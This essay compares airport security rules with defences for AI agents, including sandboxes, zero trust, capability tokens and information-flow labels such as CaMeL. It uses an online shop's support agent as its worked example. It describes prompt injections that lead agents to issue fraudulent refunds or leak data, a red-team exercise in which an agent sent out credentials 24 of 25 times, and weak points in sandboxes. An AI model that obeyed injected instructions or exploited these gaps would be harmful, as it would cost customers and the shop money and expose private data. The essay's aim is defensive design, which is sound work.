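The most serious objection to this view is that when an interface makes models interchangeable, the rest of the system can easily carry on after a replacement as if nothing had changed. The refund tool accepts an order number and an amount. The old model requested a refund when it found two payments for one order. The new model might also request one when a customer merely sounds upset. Its requests would have the right form, a valid credential and an amount below the limit, so the payment system would pay them, and the refunds would look like last month's in the log.

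Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tended to finish tasks prematurely as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the program that ran it in a loop. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same program, the habit had disappeared and the resets were "dead weight". This change was an improvement, and one anecdote isn't enough to establish how often a new model behaves worse. But it shows that behaviour can change with a new model while the program around it stays the same.

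Defenders of the design can point out that the log lets the shop test a new model by replaying old cases with the real tools disconnected and comparing the decisions. If the new model refunds every tearful customer, a few dozen cases should reveal it. Rare faults are harder to find. If the new model makes a damaging mistake in one case out of 5,000, a replay of 500 cases has only about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. A 95 per cent chance would require about 15,000 cases, which a support desk handling a hundred a day would take five months to accumulate. Even then, the replay would not test the model against tricks invented after those cases were logged.

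The shop can probably accept this for refunds, because the limit caps each loss and somebody who looks at the weekly total will notice if it doubles. But a single bad change made with the deployment tool reaches every visitor to the website before there is any total to look at, so the shop needs something that examines each change before it goes through.

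## The case for one firm boundary with checks at the crossing

The shop needs a checkpoint to examine each website change before it goes live. People who hold the third view would protect everything that matters this way. They would put the live website, the customer records and the payment system behind a boundary with a few openings, and check whatever goes through them.

The best argument for a single boundary is that it takes less work to maintain. Suppose the shop runs 12 programs and has 30 tables, folders and outside accounts that the programs might use. That makes 360 pairs of program and resource, and someone could set the permission wrongly for any of them. If all 12 programs have to go through the same five openings in the boundary, the shop has five sets of rules to maintain and five logs to read when something goes wrong. It may even be able to afford a person to staff one of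 the openings.

A check at the crossing also works even if nobody predicted how the trouble would start. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) points out that keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them equally well against a careless user, an attacker, or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task. It adds that a tight perimeter lets an agent work unattended inside it, which matters because people who have to approve every step soon stop reading what they approve.

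### What airports require at the crossing

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 185/2010* (2010), which the 2015 rules replaced, required the boundary between landside and airside to be a physical obstruction that was clearly visible to the public and kept unauthorised people out. People and vehicles could enter airside, or the security restricted area within it, only if they had a legitimate reason to be there. Airports could control access to the security restricted area with either guards or an electronic system that admitted one person at a time.

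The barrier stops people from walking around the checkpoint. Workers need a legitimate reason to enter as well as a valid card, because someone may hold a card for years and still have no business in the sorting hall today. Admitting people one at a time prevents a second person from following the first in on the same card.

Screening covers people and whatever they bring with them. Under the 2010 regulation, staff were screened in the same way as passengers. Before a vehicle entered a critical part, everyone had to get out and be screened with their belongings while guards examined the vehicle. The airport then had to protect the vehicle from interference until it reached the entrance. As in the United States, workers could bring in tools forbidden to passengers if they needed them for their work, so guards had to consider the person's job as well as the object.

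American airports adopted universal screening in steps, in response to hijackings. Federal rules still allowed screening by behavioural profile alone on 10 November 1972, when three men seized a Southern Airways DC-9 in Alabama. The hijacking lasted more than 30 hours and covered about 4,000 miles and three countries before it ended in Havana. The emergency rules followed within four weeks, and universal physical screening began a month later. Hijackings by Palestinian militant groups also pushed governments elsewhere towards metal detectors.

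If screeners check only passengers who fit a profile, a hijacker who looks ordinary may not be checked at all. Universal screening checks every passenger, though it can still miss a weapon.

### The reference monitor

In October 1972, a month before the Southern Airways hijacking, a panel of computer specialists proposed a similar rule for software. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer without reading each other's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's answer, a mechanism based on what Anderson called a reference monitor.

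Whenever a program tries to read a file, run another program or use a device, the mechanism looks up the request in a table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be impossible to tamper with, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

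He applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that limit suspended, even when working for a user's program, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

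Size matters because testing alone cannot show that a system is secure. Authorised testers had succeeded in every known attempt to break into such systems, and Anderson noted that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

Security engineers call the "always invoked" requirement complete mediation. Every access to every object must be checked for authority, including during start-up, maintenance and shutdown. Engineers usually also deny access by default, so that a resource everyone forgot about stays closed. Airports don't meet this standard within the terminal, because they screen a passenger once and rely on that result for the rest of her stay. Engineers who follow complete mediation are suspicious of relying on earlier checks, since a person's authority may have changed.

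Anderson is also difficult to cite in support of an outer boundary, because his panel thought existing methods could deal with outsiders and was worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access. The reference monitor is good guidance on what a check must be like, but it does not support the idea that one check at the edge is enough.

### How an agent's sandbox works

Anthropic has documented the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI has done the same for Codex. Suppose the shop's agent is using one of these tools to repair the checkout page. It writes a command that downloads a software package, tests the new code and saves the result.

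The operating system runs the command, and any programs it starts, inside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that the limits apply to the running program, so they hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

In Claude Code's sandbox, the command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder, and any folders the user has added. Some files within the project folder are still protected from writing, including settings that an agent could otherwise edit to give itself more permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar rules for Codex, with a few read-only folders inside an otherwise writable workspace. Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading less than writing. By default, a command can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the operator lists those files for protection.

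The command needs the network to download the package. On Linux, Claude Code runs it in a separate network space with no outside connection except through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that receives and forwards requests. The proxy checks the destination's name against an allowlist of approved destinations, which is empty at first. In Codex, commands have no network access until the operator turns it on.

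If the package site requires a password, the operator can have Claude Code give the command a meaningless placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password when the request goes to an approved site. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar broker for other firms' services. It acknowledges that one key remains readable inside the sandbox, but that key can only connect the environment to OpenAI's service. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

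Since the traffic passes through the proxy, the operator can also log it there, as Anthropic recommends. For its own staff, OpenAI records which connections the proxy allowed or refused, together with the user's request and the agent's tool results, because ordinary security logs show what happened but rarely why (OpenAI, 2026).

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

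These sandboxes only partly satisfy Anderson's requirements. The protected settings files help against tampering, but the check is not always invoked. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, like an airport letting passengers through unscreened when the scanner breaks. An administrator can change these defaults or run the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The sandbox in OpenClaw, another agent, is also optional, according to the security company Sophos.

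Anthropic's experience supports the requirement that the mechanism be small and well tested. Across its products, the widely used isolation software held, and the flaws were in parts its engineers had built around it. In one case, files from a user's folder could reach an outsider's account through Anthropic's own service, an approved destination that the product can't work without. The engineers now think of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a site opens up every function it offers. They changed the proxy to pass only requests that carry the session's own token.

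The best evidence for a hard boundary comes from an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful task, and in 25 repeats the agent sent credentials to an outside address 24 times. The request came from the user, so the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and destinations would have stopped the leak. The exercise shows that a trained model may comply almost every time when a harmful request looks routine, though 25 repeats of one task can't show how often such tricks work in general.

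A sealed environment is also harder to monitor. Business customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that runs Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Powers that should not meet

Complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request, which is difficult with agents. The proxy can verify that a request came from the support agent, but not whether the agent was following the shop's instructions or a sentence in a customer's email.

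Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. He therefore advises against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside all at once. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the data and send it off. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this weakness. Vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, which suggests that outside communication is often the easiest of the three to control.

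Meta, the owner of Facebook, turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable validation of its actions. A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the model's input.

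Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, which matters for the online shop. An agent could avoid the trifecta and still issue a fraudulent refund or make a damaging change to the website, because neither involves stealing data. Meta's rule counts both as changes.

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant. It reads untrusted content from web searches and has access to the user's private information, so Meta restricts its ability to take actions or communicate externally. A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant may visit only links returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. An agent might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it enters internal systems.

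Neither Willison nor Meta measures how much harm these rules prevent. They argue from the structure of the attack, which fails if any part is missing. Meta says its rule doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it. The properties are also rather coarse. The shop's deployment tool has two of them because it gives access to a sensitive system and changes it. Adding one stranger's email to the session adds the third, even if the agent has no customer records.

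### Dividing the shop into zones

The support agent has all three properties all day. To divide it into zones, the engineer could start with the method in Docker's *Security model*. Docker makes software for running programs in isolation, and its document lists everything that crosses into an agent sandbox's virtual machine and, separately, everything that crosses back out. Each zone then needs its own rules. Codex already has a format for these rules. OpenAI's *Permissions* calls it a profile, which is a named policy that combines rules for files with rules for network destinations.

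The design below is an inference from these sources. One agent works in a correspondence zone, where it reads a single customer's email and orders, then drafts a reply. A separate agent works in a repair zone, with a copy of the website's code, the error logs and made-up customer data. The refund tool is in a payment zone, which contains a short program that applies fixed rules and no AI model.

| Crossing | What passes | Check |
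|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to correspondence zone | One customer's email | A new session for each customer, so that one email cannot affect another case |
| Customer database to correspondence zone | One customer's orders | Software outside the model selects the customer |
| Correspondence zone to customer | A reply | It can go only to the address on the order, and a person approves any link or attachment |
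| Correspondence zone to payment zone | An order number and an amount | The order belongs to this customer, the records show a duplicate payment with no earlier refund, and the amount is under the limit |
| Live website to repair zone | Error logs and a copy of the code | Software removes customer details and credentials |
| Repair zone to live website, by day | A proposed change | Automatic tests, then approval by the website team |
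| Repair zone to live website, at night | The number of an earlier version | The website team has already approved that version |

The payment crossing works well because its check doesn't use the email. An injected instruction might get the agent to request a refund, but the program will pay only if the records show that the shop charged the customer twice. This is about as close as the shop can get to Meta's "reliable means of validation" without employing someone to watch. Refunds for damaged goods or late deliveries are harder to confirm from the records, so they have to go to a person. If one in five of the desk's hundred daily cases is of that kind and takes three minutes, the firm boundary adds an hour of staff work a day.

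The repair zone is harder to secure because, although no email enters it, its error logs often contain whatever visitors typed into a form. Its agent may therefore read a prompt injection too, and removing names and addresses from the logs won't reliably remove the injection. For this reason a person has to approve new code, but the website team has nobody on duty at night.

The last row of the table is a compromise in which the agent can only restore a version the team approved earlier when it works at night, from storage it can't alter. European airports use the same reasoning to relax their rules for "secured baggage". If yesterday's update broke the checkout page, restoring the previous version will probably fix it within minutes, but if the cause is something else, such as a change at the payment company, the page stays broken until morning.

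### The reversal of direction

An airport boundary mainly protects the aircraft and passengers on the restricted side from weapons brought in from landside. A sandbox mainly confines a suspect party that is already inside, to protect the credentials, customer records and live systems outside. This contrast isn't stated in the aviation rules or the laboratories' documents, but it follows from where they put their checks. European guards screen people entering a critical part of the airport, while a passenger who abandons her trip can return to the hall without another search. Sandboxes let in emails and web pages fairly easily and check outgoing requests most strictly.

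Airports do have to contain some arriving passengers. Under the 2010 regulation, passengers from countries outside an approved list counted as unscreened, even though they had just got off an aircraft. If they might have entered a critical part, the airport had to search whatever they could have contaminated. The direction of a check therefore depends on which zone is supposed to be clean, and danger doesn't always come from the public side.

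The shop needs both kinds of protection at the same crossing, because code that leaves the repair zone immediately enters the live website. The review has to combine an exit check for secrets the code might carry out with an entry check for damage it could do once it runs. A reviewer who only tests whether the checkout page works again may approve code that also sends every customer's address elsewhere.

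Several airport rules work equally well for crossings in either direction. A network space with no outside connection is a physical barrier, because the command can't get past it however the model interprets its orders. An instruction telling the model not to contact other sites is closer to the painted lines that mark some American airport boundaries. The rule about legitimate reasons also carries over, although the shop has to apply it to destinations. Someone should be able to name the task that requires each site on the allowlist, and should remove the site when that task ends. Anthropic's session token serves much the same purpose as checking that a staff card belongs to the person carrying it.

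The airport rule of searching after a breach works poorly for AI sandboxes. If an unscreened person gets into a departure lounge, guards can sometimes fix the failure by searching the lounge before the aircraft departs, and then reopen it. The shop can delete a contaminated sandbox even faster, but that doesn't recover customer records that have already left, so the sandbox has to stop the data before the request goes out.

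Reversing the direction also does not settle how much the zones behind a boundary should trust one another. Anthropic warns about systems in which one agent reads untrusted material and reports to another. If the second agent trusts the report more because it came from another agent in the system, any outsider's instruction passed along in the report gains authority. The payment program avoids this by checking the shop's records, but an engineer could easily have written it to accept any refund request from the shop's own agent.

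## The case against trusting anyone for being inside

A payment program that accepts any request from the shop's own agent treats the agent's position inside the system as proof of good conduct. Supporters of zero trust object to this because a check at entry establishes who someone was and what she was carrying at that moment, but is poor evidence of what she will do three hours later, or of what somebody may have talked her into since. They would authorise each sensitive action separately, when it happens, regardless of any earlier check the requester had passed.

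Airports rely on one screening for a passenger's whole stay, but they supervise their workers more closely.

### How airports supervise people they have let in

In the European Union, a worker can get an airport identity card only if she needs it for her job and has passed an enhanced background check. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/103* (2019) requires officials to establish her identity from documents and check her criminal records in every country where she has lived over at least the past five years. They must also review her jobs, studies and any gaps over the same period, along with any intelligence they consider relevant.

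Since the end of 2021, passing the check once has not been enough. Either the authorities must have a way to promptly report anything that affects her reliability, or somebody must repeat the check at least every 12 months. If she fails, she loses her card immediately, even if it had four years left.

The American rules put more of the burden on the worker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a fingerprint check covers certain crimes in the ten years before she applies. If a court later convicts her of one of those crimes, she has 24 hours to report it and hand in her badge.

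A badge also doesn't necessarily give its holder access to everything inside the airport. A European card shows the areas its holder may enter, and an American airport must be able to distinguish workers with access to a whole secured area from those with access to only part of it. Dangerous equipment requires separate permission. For example, a worker who scares birds off a European runway with a signal pistol needs an authorisation that names the pistol or its category, and guards must check that she is authorised to carry it before she takes it into a security restricted area.

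When an American airport withdraws a worker's access to a secured area, it must deny her entry immediately. Card readers can stop her at the doors, but if she is already in the sorting hall, she won't reach one until she moves on, so somebody else has to catch her. American workers with unescorted access must challenge or report anyone who isn't displaying a badge. They would miss a cancelled badge that still looks valid, but random checks can help catch it. The European Commission requires random checks of whether cards are valid and forbids patrols from following a predictable pattern.

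Some visitors may enter without a background check if they have an escort. In Europe, the escort must keep them in direct line of sight at all times. In the United States, the escort must watch closely enough to tell whether a visitor is doing something other than what the access was granted for. The American rule comes closest to zero trust because the escort judges what a person does. A card reader registers only where a person is, so a valid badge lets a baggage handler into the sorting hall whether she goes on to load suitcases or open them. Escorting every worker would address this, but the airport would need a second workforce to do it.

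### Zero trust in an office network

*Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, uses an airport as an example of what to avoid. Passengers go through the checkpoint and then "mill about" near the gates with employees and aircraft crew, and all of them count as trusted. NIST calls such a place an implicit trust zone and advises making these zones as small as possible by moving the check closer to whatever needs protection.

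The example leaves out badges and patrols, so it is a little unfair to airports. It does fit the departure lounge, because the European duty to challenge people without a visible card doesn't apply where passengers are present.

NIST argues against relying on an outer boundary because an organisation no longer has one clear edge to defend when staff work from home and use other companies' computers. Even where there is a clear boundary, an attacker who gets through it can often move around freely. NIST therefore tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network.

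Google had come to a similar conclusion several years earlier. Ward and Beyer (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that the company was giving up its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Employees would no longer get any access from being in a Google office.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a later article with the same main title, describes how this worked. Software sorted every laptop and phone into a trust tier, using dozens of facts such as whether the device was encrypted and had the latest security patches. Each application had a minimum tier. A laptop that lacked minor patches lost access to some applications, while one that lacked a critical patch might reach only the services that could repair it. The most trusted devices could reach more sensitive data, so Google gave them the shortest-lived credentials to check more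 often that the user was really there.

To do this, Google drew on more than 15 sources of data about its devices and processed about three million changes a day. An online shop has no comparable records, but it only has to keep track of one agent with four tools.

NIST gives the example of an employee who wants to open a personnel database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop forwards her request to the policy decision point. One of its two parts, the policy engine, compares the request with her role, the state of the laptop, the database's requirements and reports of current attacks, and may also consider her recent behaviour. The engine then approves or refuses the request and logs the result.

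If the answer is yes, the second part, the policy administrator, sends a command to the policy enforcement point, a gateway directly in front of the database. The database communicates only with this gateway. The administrator can issue a credential for this session alone, and the gateway opens an encrypted connection to the laptop. The connection closes when she finishes, when she fails to prove her identity again, or when there is a security alert.

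At an airport, the badge office would correspond to NIST's decision point and the locked door to the enforcement point. But the badge office may issue a card that is valid for up to five years, while the decision point makes a new decision for every session.

Authorising every session is a looser requirement than authorising every action. NIST defines zero trust in terms of decisions about each request, but its detailed principles provide for access by session and allow the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". A session with the payment system could cover one refund or four hundred, so an engineer who wants each refund authorised separately has to add that rule.

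### The confused deputy

Even a separate check on every action can fail. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from the 1970s, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write notes for finding errors.

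The compiler also kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records, so the company lost its billing information.

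A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for their purposes. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* point out that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the system. Nobody had skipped a check, but the operating system had no way to determine which source lay behind a given request.

Hardy considered having the compiler check for file names in the system directory. He rejected this because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the compiler's code, and because some requests to write there might be legitimate. The episode convinced him that computers needed capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. A customer could then give the compiler a capability only for a file the customer was already allowed to change. The compiler would use that capability to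 write the notes and its own to write the statistics.

The support agent is in a worse position than the compiler. A Tymshare customer influenced the choice of file through a single command-line argument, so an engineer could have attached the customer's authority to that argument. The text of a customer's email reaches the model mixed in with the shop's instructions, so there is no separate argument to attach the customer's authority to.

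NIST warned of this danger in 2020, saying that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. It also said such agents may not have to prove their identity as rigorously as people do, for instance needing only a single key where an employee would need a second form of identification. NIST says its principles don't cover dealings with the anonymous public, because an organisation can't impose its internal rules on customers. Much of the support agent's input comes from these customers.

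### Giving an agent its own identity

A company has to know which agent is acting before it can know whom the agent is acting for. The shop's old reporting account didn't show which agent was acting, because the agent and the analyst's sales report both used it. Giving the agent a separate identity fixes that. With delegated authority, the credential also records the person or case the agent is working for, and it should permit no more than that job requires.

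The credential should also expire quickly, for much the same reason that airports need random card checks. Cancelling a credential only helps if the receiving system checks whether it has been cancelled. If a payment system checks only a token's signature and expiry date, a thief can keep using the token until it expires, even after the owner cancels it. A ten-minute lifetime limits this misuse to at most ten minutes.

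NIST is working on how to apply these ideas to AI agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST (2026) asked companies how they identify, authorise and audit agents, and how they limit prompt injection. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence good enough that nobody can later deny having taken an action.

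More than 600 formal responses came in, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference announcement. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (with "SI" where the original paper had "AI"), offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis. NIST has planned a demonstration and received plenty of advice, but it has not yet produced a standard from the project that the shop could adopt.

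One response came from Project Navi, a company that proposes running a software-development agent in three separate containers. The first holds the untrusted agent, the second a hardened broker, and the third a privileged program that carries out the work. Permission takes the form of a "capability lease", which sounds like Hardy's token with a time limit, and a person gives informed consent. This is a design rather than a test result, though Anthropic's session tokens already do some of what it describes.

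The best-known recent argument for treating agents this way is *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October 2026 by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella (2026) begins by noting that engineers could trace older software's behaviour to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. Companies nevertheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions.

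Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models as possible insiders. He assumes only that any capable party with access can make mistakes or come under someone else's control, not that models are malicious. He wants the controls on access and action to sit outside the model, and he links this to a 1970s security principle, in effect Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the checking mechanism. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and no model should be the only judge of its own work. Nadella supports using models to test one another, but he warns that a company could end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

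Neely (2026) reports in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that Nadella repeated the argument to a bank's audience in Sydney in November, saying that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. The advice is sensible, although it also suits Microsoft's business, since the company sells software for managing all three.

The comparison with employees is weakest at the background check. A new model has no five-year history of jobs and residences to examine, and a trial on old cases is closer to a probation period than to a background check. A baggage handler also knows she could lose her job or go to prison, but it isn't clear that the prospect of losing a permission deters a model. If the shop can rely less on vetting and deterrence, it has to rely more on limiting each action. This seems a better reason to authorise actions one by one than any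 in Nadella's essay.

### One refund with two kinds of credential

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a €30 vase, order 1184, arrived broken. With one firm boundary, the claim would go to a person, as would about twenty others a day. An engineer who favours per-action authorisation might let the agent pay such claims, provided each payment has a narrow enough permission. The scheme below is an inference from the sources, and NIST does not prescribe it.

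She first gives the agent a standing credential to refund up to €50 on any order. The email about the vase contains a prompt injection, which causes the agent to request a €45 refund on someone else's order, number 2207. The enforcement point holds the request while the decision point checks it. The credential is valid, the action is permitted and the amount is under the limit, so the decision point approves the payment. It would also approve the next ten requests like it. This repeats Tymshare's mistake, even though the shop authorised every action.

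Next she tries a credential tied to the case. When the email arrives, software outside the model matches it to order 1184 and opens a case. The decision point then issues a credential that allows one refund of up to €30 on that order and expires after half an hour. An intermediary program holds the credential and attaches it to refund requests from that case.

| The agent requests | With the standing credential | With the credential for the case |
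|---|---|---|
| €30 on order 1184 | Approved | Approved |
| €45 on order 2207 | Approved | Refused: wrong order and too much |
| Another €30 on order 1184 | Approved, unless a separate rule prevents repeat refunds | Refused: already used |
| A first €30 on order 1184, the next day | Approved | Refused: expired |

A refusal is useful in itself. The log links it to one case, so the staff know which email to read.

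The scheme depends on how the software chooses the order. If the agent could obtain a credential by supplying any order number, the stranger could choose the number in the email, and the confused deputy problem would occur one step earlier. The sender's address is also weak evidence, because people can forge it. A claim form inside the customer's account would be safer.

The credential also can't prove whether the vase is broken. A customer who lies about it gets €30, but the lie can't affect anyone else's order.

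### When permitted actions add up

Critics of this view point out that a series of permitted actions can do harm that no single one would. The shop's twenty daily claims average €30 each and cost it €600 a day. If a group of fraudsters placed real orders and sent in another twenty false claims a day, each claim would have its own case and valid credential, and the shop would lose another €600 a day. NIST itself warns that checking each request in isolation can miss an attack that stays within the requester's normal role.

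NIST's answer is to take history into account. If someone in a personnel department usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert. The shop could similarly stop automatic refunds once the daily total reaches €1,200, twice the usual amount. This would stop a sudden surge of false claims, but fraudsters who stayed just below the limit could still take almost €600 a day, or nearly €18,000 a month. A lower limit would block more fraud, but it would also deny automatic refunds to honest customers when genuine claims surge, such as after a courier drops a pallet of vases.

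History is also less informative about an agent than about an employee, because when the shop replaces its model, the record of normal behaviour describes the old one. For the first few weeks, when the staff know least about the new model, the alarm may go off for harmless reasons or miss real trouble.

Constant checking also has drawbacks. NIST warns that repeatedly asking people to prove their identity while they are behaving normally makes a system hard to use. At Google, Osborn and colleagues found that exceptions made the system more complex and made it harder to explain why someone was denied access. They gave every exception an owner and an expiry date, and built a tool to trace the reasons for a decision. The decision point itself could also break down.

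Much of the objection to repeated checks is that they burden people, and supporters of zero trust have a good reply. Software can present a credential a thousand times a day without difficulty, so the shop can check every refund automatically and save its staff's attention for new website code. The checking system could still break down, but a few hours without refunds would do little damage.

Their reply is weaker when the harm comes from combining different kinds of action, which can't be added up the way refunds can. Suppose the agent may search old cases to see how the staff handled similar claims, and an injected sentence leads it to copy another customer's address from an old case into its reply about the vase. The search is allowed and the reply goes to the right person, so the agent's identity, the case number and the destination all pass the decision point's checks. To refuse the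 reply, the decision point would also need information about where the words in it came from.

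## The case for tracking what moves instead of where it is

A label on the other customer's address could have stopped the reply about the vase. If the label had allowed only that customer and the support desk to read the address, software could have checked the recipient against it and blocked the message, without needing to check which agent was writing or which case it was working on.

Supporters of information-flow control argue that the risk data poses depends on its origin and contents, so protection should follow it through every zone. A stranger's email is as risky in the payment zone as in the mailbox, and an address is as private in a draft reply as in the database. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's prompt injection. On that assumption, decisions about sensitive actions should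 depend on records about the data, which ordinary software can check, rather than on the model's judgement.

### Bags, boxes and connecting passengers

Airports already protect some things this way. The European Union requires every piece of hold baggage to be classed as accompanied or unaccompanied. A suitcase is accompanied if the passenger who checked it in is travelling on the same flight, so its status can change even when nobody has touched it and its contents are the same. If the owner doesn't turn up at the gate, the airline may not carry the suitcase unless something beyond the owner's control separated them or the suitcase has been through appropriate security controls.

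A bag's screened status also has to last until take-off. Airports and airlines must protect hold baggage from interference from the time it is screened or accepted by the airline, whichever comes first, until the aircraft leaves. Cargo must be screened if it hasn't been adequately protected since security controls were applied to it. A seal on a bag or container lets people who handle it later rely on a check that somebody else made, though it doesn't make the contents any safer.

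Cargo rules depend even more on origin. An airline may accept a box only if the airline has applied security controls itself or a recognised party has confirmed and accounted for them. That party may be a regulated agent, such as a freight forwarder that ensures the controls on other people's goods, or a known consignor, a business that ships its own goods and whose procedures are good enough for any aircraft. The European Union's framework law also defines an account consignor, whose procedures are good enough only for aircraft that carry no passengers. Two identical boxes on the same cart may therefore be allowed on different kinds of aircraft if different firms packed them.

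One-stop security applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose a woman flies from Lisbon to Tokyo and changes planes in Frankfurt. Because she comes from another member state, Frankfurt may let her and her cabin bag through without a second screening, unless Portugal or the European Commission has given notice that passengers on her flight can't be considered properly screened. A passenger arriving from outside the European Union gets the same treatment only if the Union has recognised the security standards of the country she flew from as equivalent to its own. The version of the law dated 2 August 2026 keeps these rules and describes one-stop security for all flights to and from the rest of the world as a goal, to be reached through agreements with other countries. In 2026, a connecting passenger's treatment therefore still depends on where her journey began.

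The law also forbids screened departing passengers from mixing with arriving passengers from countries without that recognition. Once they mix, nobody can be sure what they have passed to each other, so the whole group can be trusted only as much as its least-checked member. Computer scientists have a formal version of this rule.

### How labels combine

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the US research organisation MITRE, produced a mathematical model of military secrecy for the Air Force. Every document, user and program has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. A program may read only documents at or below its own level, and may write only to documents at or above it. The second rule is meant to stop a program that runs with a general's clearance from copying secrets into a public file, but it also blocks harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation from the general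 to an uncleared colleague.

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed both rules in 1977 to protect integrity, meaning the trustworthiness of data. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. In one version of Biba's model, a program may read less trustworthy data, but its own integrity level then drops to match. This version suits a support agent better, because the agent has to read email from strangers.

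Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), published between these two papers, covers both kinds of label. Denning orders labels so that A ⊑ B means data labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. Any two labels have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that includes the restrictions of both. Anything computed from several inputs takes the join of their labels.

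*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies Denning's rule to AI agents with a two-part label. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted input makes the output untrusted. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When inputs are combined, only people allowed to read all of them may read the output.

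Suppose the agent writes its refund request for the €30 vase from the customer's email and the shop's order record, which includes a private note about possible fraud. The labels, invented for this example, combine as follows:

(U, {customer, support, finance}) ⊔ (T, {support, finance}) = (U, {support, finance})

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that software could apply to this result. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the request and all its details are trusted. The confidentiality policy allows information to go out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the information. The refund request satisfies the confidentiality policy, because only finance staff read what goes to the payment system, but it violates the integrity policy because the email is untrusted.

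A reply to the customer written from the same two sources would fail the confidentiality test, because the customer isn't allowed to read the fraud note. That result is right if the reply quotes the note, but a nuisance if it only apologises for the broken vase. The software can't distinguish the two cases, because nobody can reliably trace which of a model's input words shaped which output words. The cautious rule therefore assumes that every input word influenced the whole reply.

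The refused refund is a bigger problem, because every refund at this desk starts with an email. The shop needs to use the email's contents without letting them determine the action. The two best-known designs, CaMeL and FIDES, do this by hiding untrusted text from the model that picks the tools.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models, a privileged one with tools and a quarantined one without. Willison (2025) explains CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's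 meeting.

The privileged model receives only her request, never the email itself. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the last email, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to whatever address comes back.

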